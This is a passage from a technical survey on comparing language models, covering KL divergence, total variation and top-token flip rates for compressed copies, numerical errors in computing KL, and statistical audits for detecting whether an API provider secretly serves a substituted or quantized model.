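| Model and test | 4-bit scheme | Accuracy | Original's accuracy | Flips | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | mixed | 32.2% | 32.1% | 2.5% | 0.055 |
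| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | uniform | 32.1% | 32.1% | 2.9% | 0.221 |
| Teuken-7B, everyday physics | mixed | 69.2% | 68.9% | 3.4% | 0.136 |
| Teuken-7B, everyday physics | uniform | 68.7% | 68.9% | 4.8% | 0.560 |

The uniform scheme has about four times the TV of the mixed one but only slightly more flips. One likely reason is that TV covers the whole vocabulary, while the answer depends only on which offered option the model gives the highest probability. Much of the shift in probability may have been between tokens that don't affect the answer. The paper proves that grouping tokens into answers can reduce TV but never increase it.

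Counting flips can also miss a change entirely. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two small models answered "true" every time, both before compression and at every level down to 2 bits. Their accuracy stayed at 62.2% with no flips, and both numbers would have been the same even if the models had become much less sure of "true".

### How many tokens change at a given distance

Compression papers often report an average KL, such as 0.05 nats, but not how many of the model's choices changed. Felicio worked out how to convert one into the other. She compared 802 altered copies of 19 open models with their originals, using teacher forcing on five sets of texts, and counted a flip whenever the top token changed. The copies covered nine kinds of change, including several forms of quantization and pruning, layer removal, and random noise added to the weights.

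Average total variation distance (TV) can be read almost directly as the share of top tokens that changed, or flipped. The median copy had 1.05 flips per unit of TV, and 95% of copies had between 0.89 and 1.29. An average TV of 0.03 therefore means that about 3 in 100 top tokens changed.

A simple case shows why the ratio is close to one. Suppose only two tokens compete at each position, and let the lead be the top token's logit minus the other's. Suppose leads of every size are equally common, with a share ρ of positions for each unit of lead. Compression changes the lead by an average of d and is equally likely to raise or lower it. The top token flips when the lead falls by more than its original size, which happens in a share ρd/2 of positions. The TV at a position is about q(1 − q)d, where q is the top token's probability. Summing this over all leads also gives ρd/2, so the share of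 flipped positions equals the average TV.

Real text differs from this case in two ways that roughly cancel. Small leads are more common than large ones, which raises the number of flips per unit of TV, and tokens outside the top two account for some of the TV, which lowers that number. The ratio therefore tends to hold but isn't guaranteed. Felicio proved a strict upper limit that allows far more flips, and the median copy reached only 16% of that limit.

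#### Where the square root comes from

KL has a different relation to flips. For small changes it is half the variance of the logit changes, as the section on Fisher information showed, so it grows with d². Flips grow with d. Flips therefore grow with the square root of KL:

flip rate ≈ κ √KL

Here κ is a conversion factor that depends on the model and the text. When Felicio fitted the exponent instead of assuming it was 0.5, it averaged between 0.48 and 0.53 for each set of texts. The relation starts to bend above about 0.25 nats and no longer holds for 2-bit models, where nearly every top token changes.

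Because the flip rate is about proportional to the square root of KL, a reduction in KL overstates the reduction in flips. Google released versions of its Gemma-3 models that it had trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Their KL was 29% to 57% of the figure for ordinary 4-bit copies, but their flip rate was 55% to 77% as high. This is close to the 54% to 75% that the square roots of 0.29 and 0.57 predict.

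The larger problem is that κ varied from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts, so a KL of 0.01 could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of top tokens changed. For a single model, changing only the text shifted κ by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

#### Why averaging distorts the comparison

Most of this variation comes from taking the square root of KL after averaging instead of before. Reports average KL over all tokens, and readers then take the square root of that average, but flips depend on the square root at each token. The order makes no difference if every token has the same KL, but it matters a lot if a few tokens account for most of the total.

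This example uses two invented texts of 100 tokens each. The first is a story, where many words could plausibly come next, and compression changes every prediction a little. The second is a solution to a mathematics problem, where most tokens are nearly certain, and compression changes only ten predictions. The last column is calculated using the ratio in Felicio's data, where the flip rate was about half the average of the per-token square roots.

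| Text and copy | KL at each token | Average KL | Average of √KL | Expected flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, copy 1 | 0.01 at all 100 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics, copy 1 | 0.1 at ten, 0 at the rest | 0.01 | 0.032 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics, copy 2 | 0.2 at ten, 0 at the rest | 0.02 | 0.045 | 2.2 |

Copy 1 has the same average KL on both texts but about three times as many flips on the story as on the mathematics. If one paper reported the KL of copy 1 on the story and another reported the KL of copy 2 on the mathematics, copy 2 would look twice as far from its original, although fewer than half as many of its tokens changed. Within the mathematics text, the copy with the higher KL also has more flips.

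Felicio found the same pattern in real data. She took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the lower distance.

| Copies compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by TV |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same texts | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is therefore a nearly perfect guide for comparing methods on one model and one set of texts. TV is much safer for comparing numbers from different papers. Averaging the square root of each token's KL would also avoid most of the problem, but few reports give that figure. An engineer who can run both models can count the flips, which takes no more work than computing either distance.

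#### Predictions that failed

Felicio also tested her findings by publishing predictions before collecting new data. The first test used eight of the same models on a new kind of text, computer code. The square-root relation held for all eight, as did the ratio of flips to TV, which was between 0.98 and 1.05. Three predictions about KL failed for at least half of the models. One of these, that all compression methods would stay within 5.5% of a single curve relating KL to flips, failed for every model. That limit was strict, since only 38% of the original data would have met it, but the deviations on code were also about three times as large as before. Pruning half the weights caused more flips than expected from its KL. So even for one model and one set of texts, KL can be a poor way to compare very different compression methods.

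The second test used three new models and included copies made with real compression software, whereas the main study had mostly simulated compression. The ratio of flips to TV was in the expected range for 37 of 38 such copies, but it fell to about 0.91 on code for one model, Mistral-Nemo. Felicio had also predicted that TV could be used to forecast flips on one set of texts from results on another, with a typical error of at most 10%. The errors were 9.5%, 9.8% and 15.6%, so the prediction failed for one model. The errors for KL were between 34% and 53%.

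The number of flips per unit of TV can vary widely with the compression method. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed a different type of model, a small one that reads a question and gives a probability to each of several named options. A flip here is a change in the chosen option. Rounding the weights produced 0.92 flips per unit of TV, close to Felicio's figure, but removing layers produced only 0.07. Removing the top seven layers lowered the model's average confidence from 92% to 35%, but the model usually still preferred the same option. This resembles raising the temperature, which moves a lot of probability without changing the order of the options.

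For rounding, the ratio rose to 1.83 on questions unlike the model's training data, although Khan and Tiwari had also expected it to fall below 0.6 there. The model was close to a tie 59% of the time on these questions, compared with 4% on familiar ones, so the same shift in probability likely changed more choices. A developer who tests a compressed model only on familiar questions could badly underestimate how many decisions changed. With one 4-bit scheme, 4.3% of decisions changed on familiar questions and 21.4% on unfamiliar ones.

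### Whether the changes help or hurt

Neither KL nor the rate of top-token flips shows whether a compressed model is worse. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B (see the second section) that had nearly the same KL and flip rate, but accuracy fell 33.3 points with magnitude pruning and rose 4.8 points with Wanda.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the amount of change from its effect with a simple formula:

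copy's score = original's score + V(2f − 1)/N

N is the number of questions. V, the volume of disagreement, is the number of questions whose answers flipped between correct and incorrect. The direction of disagreement, f, is the share of those flips that were improvements. Suppose the original answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. One compressed copy flips 20 answers, of which 5 are improvements, and scores 69.0%. Another flips 60, of which 33 are improvements, and scores 70.6%. Measured by flips, the second copy is three times as far from the original as the first, but it has the higher score.

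To see which part KL measures, they tested 28 quantized copies of a Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model, on a range of benchmarks. The table gives rank correlations with KL for all copies and for those with the lowest KL, which they treat as close to the original.

| Correlation of KL with | Qwen, all 28 | Qwen, 17 near-original | Devstral, all 41 | Devstral, 16 near-original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
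| Average benchmark score | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| Volume | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Direction | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.86 | −0.41 |

Across all copies, a higher KL usually meant a lower score, mainly because the most heavily compressed copies were far from the original and clearly damaged. Among the near-original copies, KL still correlated with the number of flips but only weakly predicted whether the flips helped. Perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts a text), agreement on the top token and several other versions of KL gave much the same result.

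KL also failed to predict which of two Qwen copies would solve a given programming problem. When exactly one copy solved a problem, it was the one with the lower KL on that problem only 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

The zero correlation warrants caution. Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff for "near-original" so that the correlation below it would not be statistically significant, which makes the result partly circular. As a check, they instead selected copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and got correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But selecting copies with similar scores also tends to weaken any correlation with the score. With only 16 or 17 models, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate one.

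All four authors are also affiliated with ByteShape, a company that publishes quantized models. One of its models was in the Qwen test and had a KL just above the cutoff, so the company has an interest in showing that a slightly higher KL does no harm. The formula is just arithmetic, so this interest doesn't affect it.

Researchers still use KL to estimate the quality of compressed models. *G²PTQ* (2026), which proposes a quantization method, calls it a "reliable proxy" for overall degradation and cites Dutta and colleagues for a strong correlation with accuracy, but the 0.981 they reported was the correlation between KL and flips. *QDA* (2026), which uses AI agents to design quantization schemes, has more direct evidence. In its comparisons of pairs of candidates, the one with lower KL was also more accurate 82% of the time, against 73% for an older measure based on errors in individual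 layers. This is well above chance, but a pair is easy to order if one model is badly damaged. KL seems well suited to eliminating poor candidates, but choosing among the good ones requires benchmarks or tests on the intended task.

### Two standards for "lossless"

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, turn the difference between scores and distances into two standards. They call a copy task-lossless if it keeps at least 99% of the original's average benchmark accuracy, which is about as much as the original itself varies between runs with random sampling. They call it distribution-lossless if its expected acceptance rate is about 0.99 or more. The expected acceptance rate is one minus TV, averaged over tokens:

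expected acceptance rate = average of Σ min(P(x), Q(x)) = 1 − average TV

The name comes from speculative decoding. In practice, Helcig and colleagues sum over only the original's ten most likely tokens, which usually account for nearly all the probability.

To find the smallest copy that meets each standard, the researchers measured how sensitive each part of a model was to rounding and gave each part between 2 and 8 bits per weight. The table shows each copy's average bits per weight and the share of the original's accuracy it kept.

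| Model | Task-lossless: bits | Accuracy kept | Distribution-lossless: bits | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 100.3% | 5.70 | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 99.6% | 4.98 | 100.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 99.1% | 5.19 | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 | 99.1% | 6.55 | 99.9% |

The averages for Qwen3.5-27B leave out the layers kept at 16 bits, so the whole model averages more than 3.30 bits per weight. The stricter standard requires between 1 and 3 extra bits per weight. Benchmark scores alone would not show the benefit of those extra bits, and for Qwen3-8B the distribution-lossless copy scored lower.

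Another 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B, made with a method called QTIP, kept 99.9% of the original's accuracy but fell further short on the stricter standard, with an expected acceptance rate of 0.954. If Felicio's ratio applies, about 5% of its top tokens differ from the original's. The choice of grid also matters much more for the stricter standard. On Llama-3.1-8B, a grid fitted to the range of the weights reached an acceptance rate of 0.99 at 5.5 bits, while a symmetric grid needed 7.0 bits.

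The difference can affect users even when the answers are equally good. On school mathematics problems, the task-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B wrote 2.2% more reasoning than the original before answering, which makes it slightly more expensive to run. The distribution-lossless copy showed no significant increase.

The word "lossless" still overstates the second standard. Helcig and colleagues fed 6,531 tokens of the original Qwen3-8B's greedy responses through the distribution-lossless copy, and its top token differed from the original's at 1.9% of positions. They describe these differences as minor changes of style with no factual errors, though the sample covered only 15 prompts. A TV of 0.01 per token can also add up over a long response (see the second section). And an average over ordinary text doesn't test rare but important behavior, such as whether the copy still refuses dangerous requests.

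Helcig and colleagues report that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as KL rises, even for copies close to the original, which seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues. Both can be right if the slope is small compared with the noise in benchmark scores. For example, another 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B had a lower KL than the QTIP copy (0.015 against 0.024) but kept slightly less accuracy (99.5% against 99.9%). Helcig and colleagues also established the trend partly by adding increasing amounts of noise to the same model, whereas Nikolić and colleagues compared copies that several publishers had made in different ways.

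### When software gets KL wrong

The true KL divergence is never negative, but PyTorch, a software library many AI researchers use, sometimes returns negative values. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trace this to rounding and show that many positive values are wrong too. The errors are worst when the two models are nearly identical.

Suppose the original gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the copy gives them 0.501 and 0.499. The two terms of the KL sum are −0.000999 and +0.001001, and the total is 0.000002. Because the terms almost cancel, a small error in either one can be larger than the total. In a common 16-bit format, rounding the logarithm of 0.501 can change its term by about 0.0001, roughly 50 times the true KL. TV is less sensitive to rounding because it adds absolute differences, which cannot cancel. In this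 example TV is 0.001, and rounding the probabilities would change it by a fifth at most.

Yang and colleagues measured how 16-bit arithmetic affects the computed KL divergence between a small Qwen model and two 8-bit copies of it. PyTorch's usual function returned an average KL that was 19.0% too low for one copy and 4.4% too low for the other, with negative values for 30% and 12% of tokens. With a different averaging setting, it returned exactly zero. Another PyTorch function returned infinity for at least 97% of tokens, because many probabilities were too small for the 16-bit format and became zero.

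These errors can affect which layers engineers keep at full precision when they compress a model. To choose, they may quantize one layer at a time and rank the layers by the resulting KL. In 16-bit arithmetic, the usual function returned a negative average KL for 24 of the 28 layers and put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order. The most common setup still selected the right layers. With one alternative, four of the eight selected layers were wrong, which raised the true KL of the finished model by 9.8%.

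The standard advice is to replace negative values with zero, but this leaves inaccurate positive values unchanged. A more accurate KL function doesn't solve the problem either if the probabilities it receives have already lost precision. With such inputs, a repaired version was still off by 16.5% for one of the 8-bit copies. The solution is to compute KL directly from the logits, using a formula whose terms are never negative. This matched a high-precision calculation for every token of every copy tested.

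The problem also affects the circuit scores in the previous section, since most connections in a network have only a tiny effect on the output. In three tests on GPT-2 models with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 19% to 59% of the connections had a KL score that was negative or off by more than 10%. The 1,000 highest-scoring connections were unaffected, so the errors mainly change which minor connections pass a low threshold.

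Rounding also affects flip counts. With 16-bit logits, Felicio found that the top two tokens were exactly tied at about 1% of positions in a typical case. The software picks one by an arbitrary rule, so a flip there may be meaningless. Such ties accounted for most of the flips in copies very close to the original. She recomputed the logits in 32-bit arithmetic before studying how close the top tokens were.

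Storage limits can also introduce errors. Saving the full next-token distribution of the large Qwen model that Nikolić and colleagues tested takes about 485 kilobytes per position, so researchers often keep only the most likely tokens. If they merge all the others into a single group, as *QDA* does, the KL never exceeds the full KL. Felicio did this with the top 64 tokens and found that the full KL was typically just 0.3% higher. In some tests, Nikolić and colleagues instead dropped the other tokens and used a fixed penalty when one of the original's top tokens was missing from the copy's list. The KL then depends partly on the size of the penalty, so it is not comparable with one computed over the full vocabulary.

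## Testing whether a served model is the model it claims to be

An engineer who compresses a model can run both versions and compare their output probabilities, but a customer using a model on a provider's servers usually gets only text back. Large models are expensive to run, so a provider could save money by secretly answering with a smaller or more heavily quantized one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to hide this, such as sending only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognizing well-known test questions and sending those to the advertised one.

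Asking a served model what it is does not reliably identify it. The models that Cai and colleagues questioned could name their family and developer, but they gave correct details of their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A provider could usually make them claim to be a different model by adding an instruction.

### Equality, equivalence and non-inferiority

An auditor can test whether the served model's output distribution is identical to the reference model's, whether the distance between the two distributions is below a margin, or whether the served model is no worse than the reference model at some task. In each test, the auditor rejects a null hypothesis only if the data would be unlikely under it.

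| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | The distributions are identical | They differ, perhaps only slightly |
| Equivalence | The distance is at least the margin | The distance is below the margin |
| Non-inferiority | The served model is worse at the task by at least the margin | Any loss is smaller than the margin |

An equality test can show that two models differ, but not that they are the same. If it finds no difference, the auditor may have collected too little data, since almost any substitute would pass a test of five requests. But with enough data, the test would reject nearly every honest provider, because rounding alone makes two servers differ slightly. Equivalence and non-inferiority tests put the burden of proof on the claim of similarity, so a small sample makes them harder to pass.

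### A worked example with accuracy

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and several altered versions on the same 25,282 benchmark questions. Let b be the number of questions that only the original answers correctly, c the number that only the altered version does, and N the total. A flip here is a change in correctness, so the flip rate is (b + c)/N. For small differences in accuracy,

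drop in accuracy = (b − c)/N, with a standard error of about √(flip rate/N)

One 8-bit quantized version had a flip rate of 8.71% and scored 0.04 points higher than the original. The standard error is √(0.0871/25,282), or 0.19 points. Suppose an auditor had fixed a margin of 1 point before the test. The 90% confidence interval for the drop is −0.04 ± 1.645 × 0.19, which runs from −0.35 to 0.27 points. The upper end is below 1, so the version passes a non-inferiority test at the 5% level. The whole interval lies between −1 and 1, so it also passes an equivalence test for accuracy. This equivalence test is called "two one-sided tests" because it separately rules out a 1-point loss and a 1-point gain.

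With 500 questions and the same flip rate, the standard error would be 1.32 points. Even if both models scored the same, the interval would run from −2.2 to 2.2 points. The auditor would find no significant difference but could not rule out a loss of 2 points.

The auditor can work out the necessary number of questions in advance:

N ≈ flip rate × (1.645 + 0.84)² / margin²

The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly passing a model at 5%, and the 0.84 gives a model with truly equal accuracy an 80% chance of passing. For a flip rate of 8.71% and a margin of 1 point, N is about 5,400. Halving the margin raises N to about 21,500. The two-sided equivalence test needs about 7,500 questions for a 1-point margin, because 1.28 replaces 0.84. If each model answered a different set of questions, the non-inferiority test would need about 30,000 per model.

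Whether a drop is statistically significant is a separate question from whether it is within the margin, as these versions show.

| Version | Flip rate | Drop (points) | 90% interval | Significant drop | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 8-bit format | 8.7% | −0.04 | −0.35 to 0.27 | no | yes |
| 8B, 8-bit attention | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.48 to 1.10 | yes | not shown |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 | 1.37 to 2.09 | yes | no |
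| 70B, 8-bit attention | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.06 to 0.52 | yes | yes |

Kübler and colleagues test only for a significant drop in accuracy. They use a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which ignores every question that both models get right or both get wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain. The 8B model with 8-bit attention had roughly 1,240 losses and 1,040 gains, and chance alone would produce an excess of losses that large less than twice in 100,000 tries. The version in the first row had almost as many flips, but they split about evenly between losses and gains.

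They therefore object to Dutta and colleagues' suggestion to use the flip rate as a sign of damage. Rerunning the unaltered model with the same command flipped 1.3% of the scores, and changing the serving software or hardware flipped up to 2.8%. They are right that flips alone do not show a loss of quality, but their test ignores flips that cancel out. The version in the first row had about 2,200 such flips.

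Pooling all the questions can also hide a loss on one benchmark. A version with 8-bit weights scored only 0.11 points lower overall, not a significant drop (p = 0.21), but a test based on the worst single benchmark gave p = 0.014.

To save time, an auditor can drop questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times with some randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and found 5,604 whose score never changed. The remaining questions included 86% to 89% of the flips in two altered versions. The same number of losses is a larger share of a smaller test, so the auditor has to widen a margin set for the full benchmark in proportion.

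### Comparing sampled text

*Model Equality Testing* compares text directly, so it doesn't need questions with known answers, as accuracy tests do. In its simulations, the auditor asked for continuations of 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages and collected about ten completions of up to 50 tokens per passage from both the served model and the reference model. The test computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets, using the position-by-position kernel described in the second section. To learn how large the MMD gets by chance, the researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with both sets drawn from the reference model.

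At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. Its power was much lower when the only change was from full precision to a 16-bit format.

The researchers then tested 31 Llama services from nine providers in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. They accepted either full or 16-bit precision as genuine, and still flagged 11 of the 31. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A flag does not reveal the cause, though. Perplexity's completions were less varied than the original's, which different sampling settings could also explain. (One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper states that the company did not know about the study before publication.)

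The same test did worse when Cai and colleagues later applied it to 8-bit copies of smaller models. Its power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the false-alarm rate. Text classifiers trained to tell 8-bit copies from their originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing. *Model Equality Testing* had reported good power against 8-bit copies with similar prompts, so the test's power may depend heavily on the model and the quantization software.

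Partial substitution is even harder to detect. If a provider sends a share ρ of requests to another model, the difference between the served distribution and the real one is ρ times the difference under full substitution. The squared MMD is therefore ρ² times its value under full substitution, so replacing 10% of responses produces only 1% of that value.

### Allowing for honest differences

Providers also change a model's output for legitimate reasons. They choose a temperature, limit sampling to the most likely tokens, discourage repetition or add a default instruction, often without telling customers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore tests a served model against a range of legitimate settings. It assumes that these settings shift all responses together, while a substitute model produces some individual responses that would be unlikely from the claimed model.

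The auditor runs the claimed model locally and gives each response a score:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprisal of token t, the negative logarithm of its probability. H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance the surprisal would have if the claimed model had chosen the token. For a response of 100 tokens, each with a variance of 1, z reaches 3 when the tokens are on average 0.3 nats more surprising than expected. The auditor cancels the shared shift by picking the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch sum to about zero. The auditor then counts the responses that still score above 3. The alarm threshold is high enough to keep false alarms at or below about 5% under each of 16 to 19 honest settings.

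On 26 ordinary services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The table shows the power to detect substitution when a service claims to run Qwen3.8-27B but answers 10% of 200 requests with another model.

| Substitute | Responses up to 30 tokens, fixed settings | Responses up to 400 tokens, provider's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
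| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The last two rows are for the same older model served by two companies. With longer responses, the audit usually detected the model at one company but never at the other, so the way a provider serves a substitute can apparently hide it.

TokenRhythm also adapted the MMD test and a rank-based test to the same range of honest settings, and neither detected 10% substitution in short responses. The rank-based test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes, draws one response from the service and typically 100 from a local copy, then checks whether the service's response ranks evenly among the local ones. Older tests can lose much of their power when they have to tolerate many honest settings, but they may still detect full substitution.

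Which services pass depends partly on which settings a test counts as honest. *API-TAIL* counts 8-bit weights as honest, while *Model Equality Testing* does not. *API-TAIL* also had to include settings that penalize repeated words, because without them it would have flagged the model developer's own service.

Other audits use narrower evidence. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by their one-token answers to requests for something random, such as a number, because models give some answers more often than others. This takes little compute, but a dishonest provider could learn to recognize the questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) finds that auditors can detect 4-bit weights served in place of 16-bit ones, depending on the prompt and the model. It estimates the number of requests needed as ln(1/δ)/(εq), where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute,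 q is the chance that one of its responses reveals the substitution, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. If ε is 10%, q is 50% and δ is 5%, the auditor needs about 60 requests.

A provider could make this test much easier by sharing the random seed behind each response. The auditor could then repeat the random draws on a local copy of the model and compare the outputs token by token, instead of inferring a distribution from many samples.

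### A tolerance for one behavior

A regulator may care about a particular behavior rather than every change in wording. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) use a program to score each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity, and compare an approved model's scores with the current model's. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two score distributions is at most a tolerance, ε. To define this distance, they take each function that a small neural network can represent, compare its average under the two distributions, and use the largest difference. The distance is therefore closely related to total variation (TV) and MMD.

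The test works like a series of bets, starting with a wealth of 1. On each prompt, a network φ, trained on the earlier prompts, tries to give the approved model's score b a higher value than the current model's score b′. The wealth is then multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, whereas repeating an ordinary test would make a false alarm increasingly likely. If φ(b) − φ(b′) is 0.05 every time, the wealth reaches 20 after 62 prompts with no tolerance, after 105 with ε = 0.02, and never with ε = 0.05.

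Richter and colleagues fine-tuned the safety training out of three small models, saving ten versions of each. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared an unchanged model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

Because the test's null hypothesis is that the change is small, passing it doesn't show that a model is within the tolerance ε, as passing an equivalence test would. The test also can't detect changes that don't affect the chosen score, so a toxicity audit would pass a model that had only become worse at arithmetic.

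### What it costs to estimate total variation

A customer choosing between two providers may want to know how much their models differ, not only whether they do. Price and colleagues calculate how many queries are needed to estimate the total variation distance between two models' whole responses. Each query asks a model about the next token after a given text. In the table, n is the length of the response in tokens, K is the largest number of possible tokens at any step, ε is the acceptable error, and σ is the relative noise in the probabilities. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, so the last column is only a rough comparison.

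| What a query returns | Queries needed | For n = 500, K = 20, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | n²K/ε² | 2 billion |
| Exact probabilities | n/ε² | 200,000 |
| Noisy probabilities | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | 236,000 if σ = 0.019 |

With exact probabilities, the auditor generates a response x with the first model, multiplies each model's token probabilities for x to get P(x) for the first model and Q(x) for the second, and records 1 − Q(x)/P(x), or zero if this is negative. The average over many responses estimates the total variation distance (TV). Each recorded value is between 0 and 1, so 600 responses of any length are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 90% confidence. Price and colleagues proved that no method can improve on n/ε² by more than a constant factor.

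If the service returns only sampled tokens, the auditor has to estimate each probability by repeated sampling, and responses often contain tokens with probabilities below one in a thousand. On real data, a simple version of this approach found only a small part of the distance, even with 250,000 samples per response. It isn't clear that so many samples are necessary, since the best proven lower bound is smaller by a factor of about n.

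Noisy probabilities make a model look different from itself, and averaging repeated queries reduces this effect. When Price and colleagues compared two settings that turned out to run the same program, the estimated TV kept shrinking as they averaged more queries, whereas for two programs that differed, it leveled off above zero. They also combined many rough estimates with a few precise corrections, which reduced the number of queries needed on real data by a factor of up to about 1.3.

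### Identical weights, different software

Price and colleagues used this approach to compare vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models. Both ran the same Qwen3-0.6B weights in the same 16-bit format, sampled from the 20 most likely tokens and wrote 512 stories of 500 tokens about a robot learning to paint. The total variation distance between their outputs was 0.586, so someone who saw one story could guess which program wrote it with up to 79% accuracy.

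About half of this distance (0.29) came from stories containing a token that one program would never have produced. This can happen when a token ranks 20th in one program and 21st in the other, and it makes the KL divergence infinite. If such tokens were spread evenly, about one in every 1,500 tokens would be enough to affect 29% of the stories. The other half of the distance came from stories that both programs could write, but with different probabilities.

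The estimate changed a lot with the conditions.

| Condition | Estimated TV |
|---|---|
| Story, 20 likeliest tokens | 0.586 |
| Computer code, 20 likeliest tokens | 0.37 |
| Story, 5 likeliest tokens | 0.86 |
| Story, 100 likeliest tokens | 0.45 |
| Separate run, first 500 tokens | 0.541 |
| Separate run, all 2,000 tokens | 0.677 |

TV between whole responses grows with length, as the second section explained. In the separate run, SGLang also ran short of memory and processed the stories in smaller batches, which accounts for part of the distance. Code gave a lower value, probably because the model assigns each token a higher probability when it writes code. The two programs differed less on high-probability tokens, which are also rarely near the cutoff.

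Batching seems to matter about as much as the prompt. When Price and colleagues recomputed the probabilities of the original stories in batches of 256 and 1,024, the estimates fell to 0.363 and 0.423. The stories still came from the original run, so these figures are not the total variation distances between the programs at those batch sizes. The recalculation also kept the 100 most likely tokens instead of 20, so batching may not explain the whole drop.

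Even the scoring method can mislead an auditor. Both programs have a built-in function that returns the probability of a finished text, but it runs different code from text generation. SGLang's function gave zero probability to 37% of the stories SGLang had just written. To score the stories, Price and colleagues instead made each program generate them again, forcing it to choose the same tokens.

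Wu and Xu traced such differences to particular parts of the software, using a larger Qwen model and looking only at the first token of each response. Each of their nine configurations gave identical results when rerun, so random variation did not cause the differences. In the 16-bit format BF16, switching from the Hugging Face library to vLLM produced an average TV of 0.012, slightly more than the 0.010 from rounding the full-precision model to BF16. Two ways of computing attention always agreed on the top token at full precision but disagreed on 8.0% of prompts in BF16, because one of them rounds an intermediate result.

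These differences also affect training. Developers who train a model on rewards often generate responses with fast serving software and compute the updates with another program, assuming that both run the same model. When vLLM generated responses in BF16 and the other program scored them in full precision, their probabilities differed by more than 5% for 11.5% of sampled tokens, even before any training. The resulting error was about 3% of the update's size, compared with 0.4% for the more precise FP16 format and 11% for 8-bit weights. Wu and Xu calculated these errors for the output logits with an artificial reward, so the effect on a full training run is still unknown.

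### What "the same model" can mean

If "the same model" means the same distribution of whole responses, vLLM and SGLang were serving two different models. Allowing a margin doesn't easily fix this, because the margin would have to be above 0.586 to accept both programs in the story test. TV cannot exceed 1, so that leaves little room to distinguish an honest provider from a dishonest one. Using shorter responses or averaging over single tokens would leave more room.

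Customers who pay for a named model probably expect its published weights, but the software that runs those weights can also change the model's behavior. When Kübler and colleagues served a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B with vLLM, it scored 17.7%, while the original scored 57.2%. The same copy did much better in other software, which suggested a bug in vLLM. Cai and colleagues suggest using secure hardware to certify what a server is running. This could expose a hidden substitute without statistical tests, but it requires the provider's cooperation and would not have caught the bug.

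A customer could instead specify the behavior by naming the weights, number format and sampling settings, and setting a margin on prompts that resemble the intended use. An average over all prompts may not be enough. Wu and Xu allowed up to 15% of prompts to exceed a limit on how much the token probabilities could change. Their three BF16 configurations met this standard overall, with 9% to 11% of prompts over the limit, but the share was 27% to 34% among prompts where the top two tokens were nearly tied.

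## Whether separately trained models with similar outputs are alike

A compressed copy starts from its original's weights, but separately trained models have different weights and may compute similar outputs in different ways. A finding about one model's internals may therefore not apply to the other. How alike two models are also matters when one checks the other's work, because a checker that makes the same mistakes will not catch them.

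### When equal outputs imply equal internals

In its last step, a language model turns its final hidden state, a list of m numbers, into one logit per token. Each token also has a list of m numbers, called its unembedding. To get the token's logit, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If the hidden state is (2, 1) and the unembedding is (3, 1), the logit is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If a second model doubles the first number in every hidden state and halves the first number in every unembedding, the logit is 4 × 1.5 + 1 × 1, which is still 7, so the two models have different internals but identical outputs.

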